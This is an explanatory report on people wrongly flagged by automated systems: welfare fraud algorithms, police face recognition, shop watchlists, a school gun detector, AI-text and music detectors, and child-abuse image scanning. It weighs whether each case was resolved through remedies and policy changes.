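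The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided automatically and found no fraud in 93% of them. In a wider review that followed, the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated cases and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, the state had wrongly accused about 44,000 people of fraud.

In this real-world example of human review, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not, but nearly 10,000 people still received a false finding that involved staff. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, perhaps ones in which the claimant had replied, which would have made it easier to reach the right answer. The agency's reviewers may also have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague's decision than a computer's.

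The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded money it had wrongly collected. Claimants who sued over the seizures spent seven years litigating against the state in its courts, partly over whether they could claim damages at all. Some went bankrupt before the state agreed in 2022 to settle for US$20 million.

### Has the pattern stopped?

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had emigrated. Parents who leave the UK for more than about eight weeks usually lose the benefit, so HMRC compared claims with the Home Office's records of international travel. Those records often showed a departure but no return. For example, a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed a land border where nobody checks passports. HMRC treated the missing return as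 a sign of emigration, and families had to prove that they lived in the UK, which thousands did.

In a pilot, HMRC had checked whether the parent was still on a British payroll, which is good evidence that someone has not emigrated. It dropped that check when it expanded the scheme and restored it after journalists reported the errors. HMRC also apologised and promised to repay families who had missed out. The mistake came to light within months, while Robodebt's lasted four years, and the sums were smaller. But as with Robodebt, the agency took a gap in its records as proof against a person, removed a check that might have caught the error, and left the person to disprove the claim.

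Amsterdam took more care when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city left out nationality and gender and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, as one might expect from a model trained on past investigations. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank in tests.

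In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications and found it was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding more cases worth investigating. The city abandoned it that year. This seems to be both a failure of fair modelling and a success of testing. The city still has to decide whom to investigate, and its caseworkers' own choices may be just as uneven.

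### The four tests applied

None of the four cases of widespread false accusations passes all the tests for being resolved. The table includes Amsterdam's pilot for comparison.

| Case | Label removed? | Person compensated? | System corrected or withdrawn? | Fewer false labels shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Largely: refunds and cancelled debts | In part: A$475 million due by the end of 2026 | Yes: debts based on averaging alone ended in 2019 | For averaging only |
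| Dutch childcare benefit | In part: some parents cannot tell whether they had a label | In part: about 16,000 await a decision | Yes: the model and the all-or-nothing rule are gone | No |
| MiDAS | Largely: the state reversed about 44,000 findings | In part: refunds and a US$20 million settlement | In part: fully automated fraud findings ended in 2015 | No |
| UK child benefit | For families HMRC accepted as resident | In part: missed payments restored | In part: payroll check restored | No |
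| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot only | Pilot only | Yes: abandoned in 2023 | Tested, and the model did not improve on caseworkers |

Robodebt comes closest to being resolved. Centrelink no longer averages income, so it cannot produce false debts that way, and we hardly need a count to apply the fourth test to that error. This doesn't show whether Centrelink now sends fewer false debts overall. Compensation is still the weakest part of the Australian outcome, because a few thousand dollars cannot make up for a suicide or a lost home.

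A Dutch case shows how the question of whether someone was falsely labelled at all can remain unresolved for years. A woman asked the benefits service for the payment due to parents whom it had wrongly marked for "intent or gross fault". The service refused because it had found no sign of the mark in its systems, and she had no way to check. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State ruled that "no label found" is not a sufficient answer, and that the service must explain which systems it searched and how. The service has ten weeks to take a new decision in her case. The mark could be recorded in any of several systems, and the service had changed its search method as recently as March.

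## What happened to people wrongly picked out by face recognition and camera alerts?

A false face match can put people in jail before they know anyone suspects them, whereas a false fraud flag usually costs them money. Police face recognition uses a learned model to find lookalikes, and people then decide which of them, if any, to pursue.

### From a photo of a screen to a warrant

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, after face recognition software matched him to the suspect, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, and Dillon sued in June 2026. His lawyers include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for limits on police use of face recognition.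 The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives one side's detailed account of the investigation. The match, the arrest and the dropped charges are established, but the claims about what officers knew and left out are allegations.

An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. Dillon's lawyers believe that police searched with these photographs. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera, and a still exported from the original video would have been sharper. The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. The man had probably ordered through an app, so police might have found an account in his name. According to the complaint, O'Connell did not follow up either lead.

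A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search on a statewide system, which held more than 38 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Such searches return a list of candidates, but O'Connell's notes record one name and "a 93% match on facial features". The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the other candidates, their scores or a warning about the poor picture. That information could have prevented the mistake, because an officer would have had reason to doubt the first name if other candidates had scored close to 93%.

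O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and that O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man. If so, this resembles the strong form of automation bias, because O'Connell had heard the contrary evidence. But O'Connell had also compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage, so he may have relied on his own judgment as much as on the software. That comparison was a weak check, since the software selects people who look like the suspect. Looking for the scar in the footage would have been a better check.

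In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's, and she wrote that she was completely sure it was him. She had been busy on the night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, and more than two months had passed. The line-up was also flawed because Dillon was likely to look more like the culprit than the other five people did. The computer had selected him for his resemblance to the culprit, whereas police choose the other faces for their resemblance to the suspect. A witness guessing at random would pick the suspect one time in six, but a witness who remembered the culprit well would pick the lookalike more often. The complaint faults the police for never showing the photographs to the girl, but she might have made the same mistake.

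Two days later an analyst reported that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This did not clear him, because he could have travelled in another car. But it was harder to explain how someone who lived more than 300 miles away could be a regular customer.

The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application presented the 93% match and the manager's choice as if they supported each other. According to the complaint, it left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. The prosecutor and the judge were two more human reviewers, but neither had been given this evidence.

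Dillon spent a night in jail, paid US$1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out, and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, based on the dates in the complaint (the figure is stated as 69 in the complaint itself). Jacksonville Beach police responded to criticism by pointing out that the State Attorney's Office decides on warrants. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had supplied the match, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" for offering a face match as probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest.

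Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule against relying on a face recognition match alone. It required officers to make the "agency's own identity determination", but did not explain what counted as one. An officer could easily think a line-up satisfied the rule.

### What changed in Detroit

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The face recognition search had used a poor still from the shop's cameras, and Williams's old driving-licence photograph was only ninth on the list of candidates. A security contractor who had watched the footage, but had not been in the shop during the theft, picked him from a line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

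The department's first policy, from 2019, already treated a match only as a lead, according to Biometric Update. But in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after another false match and another line-up. That August the police chief announced stricter rules, and in June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for US$300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*).

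The settlement goes further than telling police to treat a match as only a lead. Police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up, according to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. They also may not hold a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. That requirement would have blocked the line-up in Dillon's case unless police had found such evidence against him.

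ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also required the department to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match plus a line-up, police must tell the prosecutor, who may then inform the defence. This could help people who never knew that software had picked them out. Police told BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that they had completed the audit, but they could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years (ACLU, 2024).

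Detroit police now run far fewer face recognition searches. Lengel (2026), in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*, reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that broke policy in 2025, though this is the department's own count.

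Fewer searches put fewer people at risk. It is less clear whether the rules on evidence protect the people police still search for. No wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's has become public, but the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 are too few to tell whether the rules work. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be a 69% chance of none in 37 searches. The figures also don't show how many violent crimes police might have solved with the searches they no longer run.

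### How long Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams spent in jail

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant to arrest Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, over bank frauds there. She says she had never been to the state. Accounts of her time in jail range from five months to six. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July 2025, she entered the jail in Fargo's county on 30 October, and she left it on 24 December. By those dates she was held for 163 days, a little over five months, with 108 in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota.

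The match may not explain all 108 days in Tennessee. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she says in her lawsuit that the authorities there first dealt with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. The delay in North Dakota had a different cause. Fargo police say they did not learn she was in the local jail until 5 December, 36 days after she arrived. On 12 December they heard that her lawyer had alibi evidence, bank records placing her in Tennessee, and she was freed 12 days later. Requesting those records earlier might have prevented the arrest.

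The software may have worked correctly. A woman captured on bank cameras had used a fake identity card, and police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the card's photograph on Clearview AI, a service that holds billions of pictures copied from the internet. It returned a social media photograph of Lipps. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched with the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fake card can carry anyone's photograph, so if this one showed Lipps, the detectives drew a false conclusion from a correct match. Her lawsuit states that she differed from the woman on camera in build, facial features and tattoos.

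Fargo's police chief first defended the investigation, then acknowledged errors a week later. He apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dropped the charges "without prejudice", which allows them to charge her again. Her lawyer says police have never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Lipps, who lost her home and car while in jail, is seeking US$10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

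Kimberlee Williams was detained for about six months. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma detained her on 23 June 2021, when an identity check turned up warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma and more than five months in Maryland, according to a letter to police from the ACLU (2026). Montgomery County dropped its charges in October, but two other counties had charged her based on the same match. StateScoop reports that she spent another two months in jail before the last charges ended in December.

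A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. According to Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, the bank investigator told Montgomery County police that the lead came from face recognition, but didn't say who had run the search or how. Police in the other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. All three police forces relied on this one anonymous search and on officers who thought the two faces looked alike, though they seemed to have reached the same conclusion separately.

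Each woman lived more than a thousand miles from the crimes, which was evidence in her favour. But the distance prolonged her detention, because she had to wait in jail in one state before officers took her to jail in another.

### How many wrongful arrests are there?

The ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Yu and Wessler had published a list of 14 names in April, starting with an arrest in February 2019. The fifteenth person is Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom Jacksonville's sheriff held for nearly three months over a car theft. Most of the people on the list are Black. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up after the software had selected that person.

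Other totals are lower because they are older or draw on different lists. The Washington Post counted at least eight in January 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth. The ACLU's total is also incomplete. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He does not appear in Yu and Wessler's list or among the cases in Dillon's complaint, and adding him brings the total to at least 16.

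All these counts depend on lawsuits and news reports, so they include only people who found out that police had used face recognition. Finding out can take years. Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest, and Christopher Gatlin's, in St. Louis, more than three years after his. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner may never appear in a count of wrongful arrests. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 after a low-confidence match, maintains that the match was false, but could not get the records he needed to challenge it. The counts also leave out people police stopped or questioned but did not arrest.

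Another reason the error rate per search is unknown is that nobody keeps a national record of police searches. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its service nearly a million times. Dividing the 16 cases by that number would not give a meaningful error rate, because several involved other systems and the true number of wrongful arrests may be far higher. Many searches also produce no arrest. To judge the danger of acting on a match, researchers would need to know how many arrests followed a match and how many of the people arrested were innocent. Detroit's audit could provide some of this information for one city if the police department published it.

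### What the police gain

Police argue that face recognition gives them leads in cases that would otherwise have none. A search of mugshots can produce a name for a stranger's photograph within minutes, and officers can then look for independent evidence, such as stolen goods or phone records. Face recognition can also help defendants. In Florida, Clearview identified a passer-by who had pulled a man from a crashed car, and the passer-by's evidence cleared the man of having been the driver.

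Mistaken witnesses put innocent people in prison long before computers could compare faces, so a ban would not end wrongful identifications. But this argument against a ban is strongest where police treat a match as the start of an investigation, and in the cases above they investigated little after the match. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told Sottile in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that there is little evidence of how well new police technologies work, so forces rely on "vendor promises". He also said that people as well as technology are to blame for most mistakes.

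American courts may be starting to require more than a face recognition match to justify an arrest. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective who had sought his arrest. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage of the case. Qualified immunity protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling concerned a match with no other evidence, so it may not help someone like Dillon, whom a witness picked from a line-up.

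Fargo's new rules are vulnerable to the same problem. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after the chief's apology, forbids arrests based solely on a match and bars officers from using other police forces' systems. A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor, and training must cover automation bias. Officers following these rules would probably have caught the mistake about Lipps, because the policy gives bank records as an example of further evidence. Unlike Detroit's settlement, the rules do not restrict line-ups that follow a match.

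### Live cameras and shop watchlists

British police also use face recognition to search stored photographs, and have arrested innocent people as a result. In January 2026 officers held a software engineer from Southampton for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had not visited. His picture was in the police database from an earlier arrest, when he had also done nothing wrong. In another case, police wrongly arrested a roofer and held him for 24 hours.

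People wrongly flagged by live cameras usually face a much shorter ordeal. The Metropolitan Police says its ten false alerts in 2024–25 led to no arrests, while correct alerts contributed to 962. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The sample is too small to measure a bias precisely, but the result justifies looking for one. A live alert is easier to correct because the person is standing in front of the officer and can show identification. Dillon had only a phone call to persuade an officer hundreds of miles away.

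Showing identification doesn't always end a stop. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after a false alert. By his account, they kept him for almost half an hour, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several documents. When wrongly flagged people have to prove who they are, they still bear the burden of the error.

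Shops have fewer safeguards than the police. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees responded by following customers, searching them, telling them to leave or calling the police. In one case, according to the FTC, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

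Both the software and Rite Aid's management of it contributed to the false matches. According to the FTC, Rite Aid put blurred pictures from security cameras and phones on its watchlist, did not test the system's accuracy before using it, and gave employees little training on false matches. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in less than five days. A single shoplifter could not have been in all those places, so a simple rule could have flagged the picture for removal. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order in December 2023 that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

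Many shops in Britain use Facewatch, a company that alerts staff when someone on its watchlist walks in. Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in London told a shopper to leave after one of these alerts. Sainsbury's blamed its staff, who had approached the wrong person, and said the technology was not at fault. The shopper had to send Facewatch proof of identity before it would confirm that they were not on its watchlist. A clear picture on the employee's screen might have prevented the mistake, though a more accurate algorithm would not have.

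A watchlist can label someone falsely. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester made a woman leave after Facewatch alerts. The software had recognised her correctly, but a shop had put her on the list, accusing her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll that she had paid for. Accuracy tests would count those alerts as successes because they measure only whether two images show the same person.

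### The crisp packet and the cancelled alert

Some camera systems look for objects instead of faces. In October 2025, software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. The software used a machine-learning model to scan security camera footage and sent suspicious images to people for review.

Staff in the school district's safety office reviewed the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within minutes. Not realising this, the principal contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police arrived, handcuffed the 16-year-old and searched him. They found no weapon and then showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

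After the software made the first mistake, the people who checked the alert rejected it, but the principal acted without knowing their decision. Automation bias therefore does not explain the second mistake. The inspector general's report on the incident also says that a correct review gives no protection if it does not reach the people who act. More training in recognising guns would have made no difference. The district needed a procedure that prevented the original alert from going to the police without the reviewers' decision, and that sent any cancellation to everyone who had received the alert.

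Omnilert, the company that makes the software, said the process had worked as intended because it quickly put the image before a human. That describes the review fairly, but a student still ended up in handcuffs. Waiting for a reviewer carries its own risk when a gun might be real. In this case, though, the reviewers had finished within minutes, and passing on their answer would have taken very little time.

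### Are any of these cases resolved?

Robert Williams's case comes closest to passing the four tests. Detroit paid him and changed its rules, but without a count of false matches, it is still unclear whether the new rules work.

| Case | Label removed? | Person compensated? | System corrected or withdrawn? | Fewer false labels shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | In part: arrest record expunged, but mugshot spread online | No: lawsuit pending | No, according to his lawsuit | No |
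| Robert Williams | Yes: charges dropped | Yes: US$300,000 | In part: stricter rules for searches, line-ups and arrests | Not directly: far fewer searches |
| Angela Lipps | In part: prosecutors could charge her again | No: lawsuit pending | In part: new rules in March 2026 | No |
| Kimberlee Williams | Yes: charges dropped | No payment reported | Not shown: the ACLU asked three police forces for changes in April 2026 | No |
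| Rite Aid's customers | In part: the FTC ordered the company to delete the images | No: the order included no payments | Yes: five-year ban | At Rite Aid only |

Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so it can no longer mislabel anyone, but the order against it did not bind other retailers. The Baltimore student's case does not fit the tests well, because staff had removed the label before the police arrived.

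Clearing Dillon's record took nearly a year. His mugshot came off the Lee County website only after a television reporter intervened, and copies remained on other sites. His lawyers believe his photographs are also still in the database used for the false match, and that he cannot remove them. A deputy had already used a face search to name him as a suspect in another case, an altercation at a bar in April 2023.

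## What happens to students, artists, tenants and account holders who are wrongly flagged?

Robert Dillon could show that he lived 300 miles from the crime. A student accused of having a chatbot write an essay often has no evidence that strong, because working alone produces no proof that nobody helped. Universities, music distributors, online platforms and screening companies accuse people less formally than the police do, but the people they accuse can still lose a job, a home or years of email.

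### What a text detector measures

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts text detectors into three families. Some measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Others compare the probabilities that language models assign to the text, without training on labelled examples. The rest are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. All three analyse only the finished text and have no information about how it was written.

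An AI flag is weaker evidence than a plagiarism match. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism software, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a copied paragraph had a source and a date, which a university could show at a hearing. An AI detector gives only a number, and its meaning can be unclear. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks whether "98% AI-generated" is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing.

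The best-known evidence of false flags is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary. Critics still quote the 61% figure, as Goldbach did in November 2026, but it comes from tests of old detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also points out that the dataset was small.

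Some newer detectors do far better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two commercial products on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT's release, when applicants almost certainly wrote without AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. They found no higher rate among international applicants. These figures count only essays labelled "AI", and for GPTZero only those labelled with high confidence. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower confidence, GPTZero's error rate per essay rose tenfold, so a university that acts on any coloured highlighting can't rely on the 0.8% figure.

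The choice of detector matters even more. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.0% and 100.0% of them. After a human editor polished the English in the same manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. A student who pays for proofreading may therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which software the university uses. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and the 13 detectors did not include the commercial products that most universities buy.

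Even a low false-flag rate adds up over a degree. If a student hands in 40 essays and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, the student has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that reacts to a student's writing style will react to it again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times.

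### When the student did use AI, with permission

Many students use AI in ways their university allows, such as improving the wording of their own arguments. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors treat such work, using 642 published abstracts whose prose an AI model had improved. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% of the earlier group and 49% of the later one.

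Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unaltered abstracts from 2013–15. Of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the researchers who wrote the later abstracts had probably used AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent abstracts in theology and 2.1% in chemistry.

Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI could therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who has AI write the whole thing and then disguises it. The experiment is an imperfect model of light editing, because the instructions asked the AI to make the prose sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. But it shows how a detector can correctly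 find traces of AI and still lead to a false accusation. The university still has to decide whether the student broke a rule.

### Six thousand referrals in a year

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI accounted for about half of the breaches it confirmed.

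These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals concerned AI but only half of the confirmed breaches did, the other half must have come from the remaining 10% of referrals. The university can therefore have confirmed no more than about 20% of all referrals. Since a quarter were dismissed, more than half must have ended some other way or remained open, unless the internal figures are wrong, as the university maintains. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

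The detector came from Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities already used. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that Turnitin states its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents. Turnitin also warns universities not to punish anyone on the score alone. ACU said it immediately dismissed any case that had no other evidence, but emails and documents seen by Bergin indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. When one paramedic student asked for further evidence, the university sent back the student's own essay without the highlighting.

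Officers also asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The paramedic student handed over dozens of pages. A nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for ACU to clear her, while her transcript showed "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it, and said it regretted the impact on some students.

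Few studies measure the strain of being wrongly flagged. UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* compared 22 students who had faced a misconduct investigation of any kind with more than 1,000 who had not. Twenty-two students are too few to show how common the anxiety is, and some may have been guilty.

### Two reviewers who each relied on the other

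Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, on a programme for autistic students, when Turnitin scored his history essay as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave him a zero and reported him. Newby had received tutoring for the essay and denied using AI, and two other detectors rated it as human writing. The university's integrity officer found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

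The professor had believed that the integrity office would evaluate the matter independently, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's summary. The officer who had made the original decision refused Newby's appeal on the ground that a faculty group had already accepted the professor's evidence. Newby nominally had several human reviewers, but none seriously addressed the contrary results.

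In January 2026 a judge held that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear the student's record, Newsday reported. The university had no rational basis for its decision and had broken its own rules on hearings and appeals, so the judge did not need to determine who wrote the essay. Most students can't take a university to court over a workshop, so the ruling will help others mainly if it leads universities to change their procedures.

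Chopra (2026) reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that American universities were turning away from detectors by October 2026. Cheating is still a real problem. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle of a programme that prohibited AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for training and responsible use instead of outright bans on detectors.

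Abandoning the software also doesn't stop people from suspecting AI use. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. In about 32% of the cases where an officer suspected AI, GPTZero had not classified the essay as AI-written. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality. An applicant whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could lose a place this way without being told of the suspicion or having a chance to respond.

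### Photographs and songs

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in October that Google's AI image detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they weren't. The detector, which people use through Google's Gemini chatbot, checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in pictures made with its AI. Checking for a deliberate signal should be more reliable than judging style, as text detectors do. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

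Earlier tests had found Gemini's answers inconsistent. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a picture posted by the White House and got three different answers. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini appeared to mix up results within one chat. The watermark itself may work well while the chatbot misreports the detector's results. Either way, a politician who has posted a real photograph has to explain why Google's tool labels it fake. The original camera file would help if the photographer kept it.

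Music platforms use detectors to screen musicians' songs for AI-generated work. 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese account of false accusations in Western music, explains why. The streaming service Deezer said in July that it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, and that up to 85% of plays of such songs in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudulent plays can divert royalties from real musicians.

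The metalcore band Zao had used the distributor TuneCore for over a decade when TuneCore questioned whether its new record, *Pillars*, used AI. At first the band could not reach a person at TuneCore to make its case, so it published its recording files. The Jamaican singer Papa Michigan answered a TuneCore flag by posting a video of the studio and the musicians who had played on the song, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026). Someone who makes music alone on a laptop has less evidence to offer, because they have project files but no witnesses.

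Boisvert (2026) reported in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, draws the most false flags. Some of these errors probably occur because ordinary audio processing leaves traces that resemble those of AI (*Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, 2026). A false flag can keep a song off streaming services or lead fans to turn on the artist. King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict.

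SubmitHub says its popular song checker is right about 90% of the time. *IncrementDET* (2026), a research system, caught 90.8% of songs from twelve known AI generators at a target false positive rate of 1%. If human musicians upload 90,000 songs a day to a service, a 1% rate would mean 900 false flags daily. *IncrementDET* advises platforms to find further evidence before acting against a musician. Staff at that service would then have to review the 900 false flags each day as well as the many correct ones.

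### Accounts closed over child abuse images

Platforms look for child abuse images in two main ways. One compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known images, which works well but can't find new ones. The other uses a machine learning model to recognise new images, but it can wrongly flag an innocent family photograph as abuse.

The best-documented case involves a San Francisco father whom The New York Times called Mark in an August 2022 report. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number, which Google also supplied.

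Google reported Mark to the authorities, and San Francisco police searched his account under a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark to tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. It told the Times that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs.

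Google's model had correctly detected a picture of a naked child, but the reviewers had to judge why someone had taken it, which they could not do from the picture alone. *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (Illingworth, 2026) describes this problem after TikTok removed Illingworth's video warning about online threats. When a system's observation is correct but the decision is wrong, a record of what the person did only confirms the observation. Mark needed evidence of his purpose, and he had it in the messages from the doctor's office and the police report, but no one at Google had to accept it.

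Similar complaints reached Meta, which owns Instagram, in 2025. The BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused several users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and that Meta restored their accounts after the BBC asked about them. Some of the users had already lost months of contact with friends or customers. Meta denied that it had a wider problem.

Platforms have strong reasons to act quickly. American law requires them to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it. In Britain, the regulator tells many services, through its codes under the Online Safety Act, to scan for known images. Missing a real case may leave a child with an abuser. That risk justifies a low threshold for asking a trained person to look, but it is a weaker reason for keeping an account closed after the police have cleared its owner.

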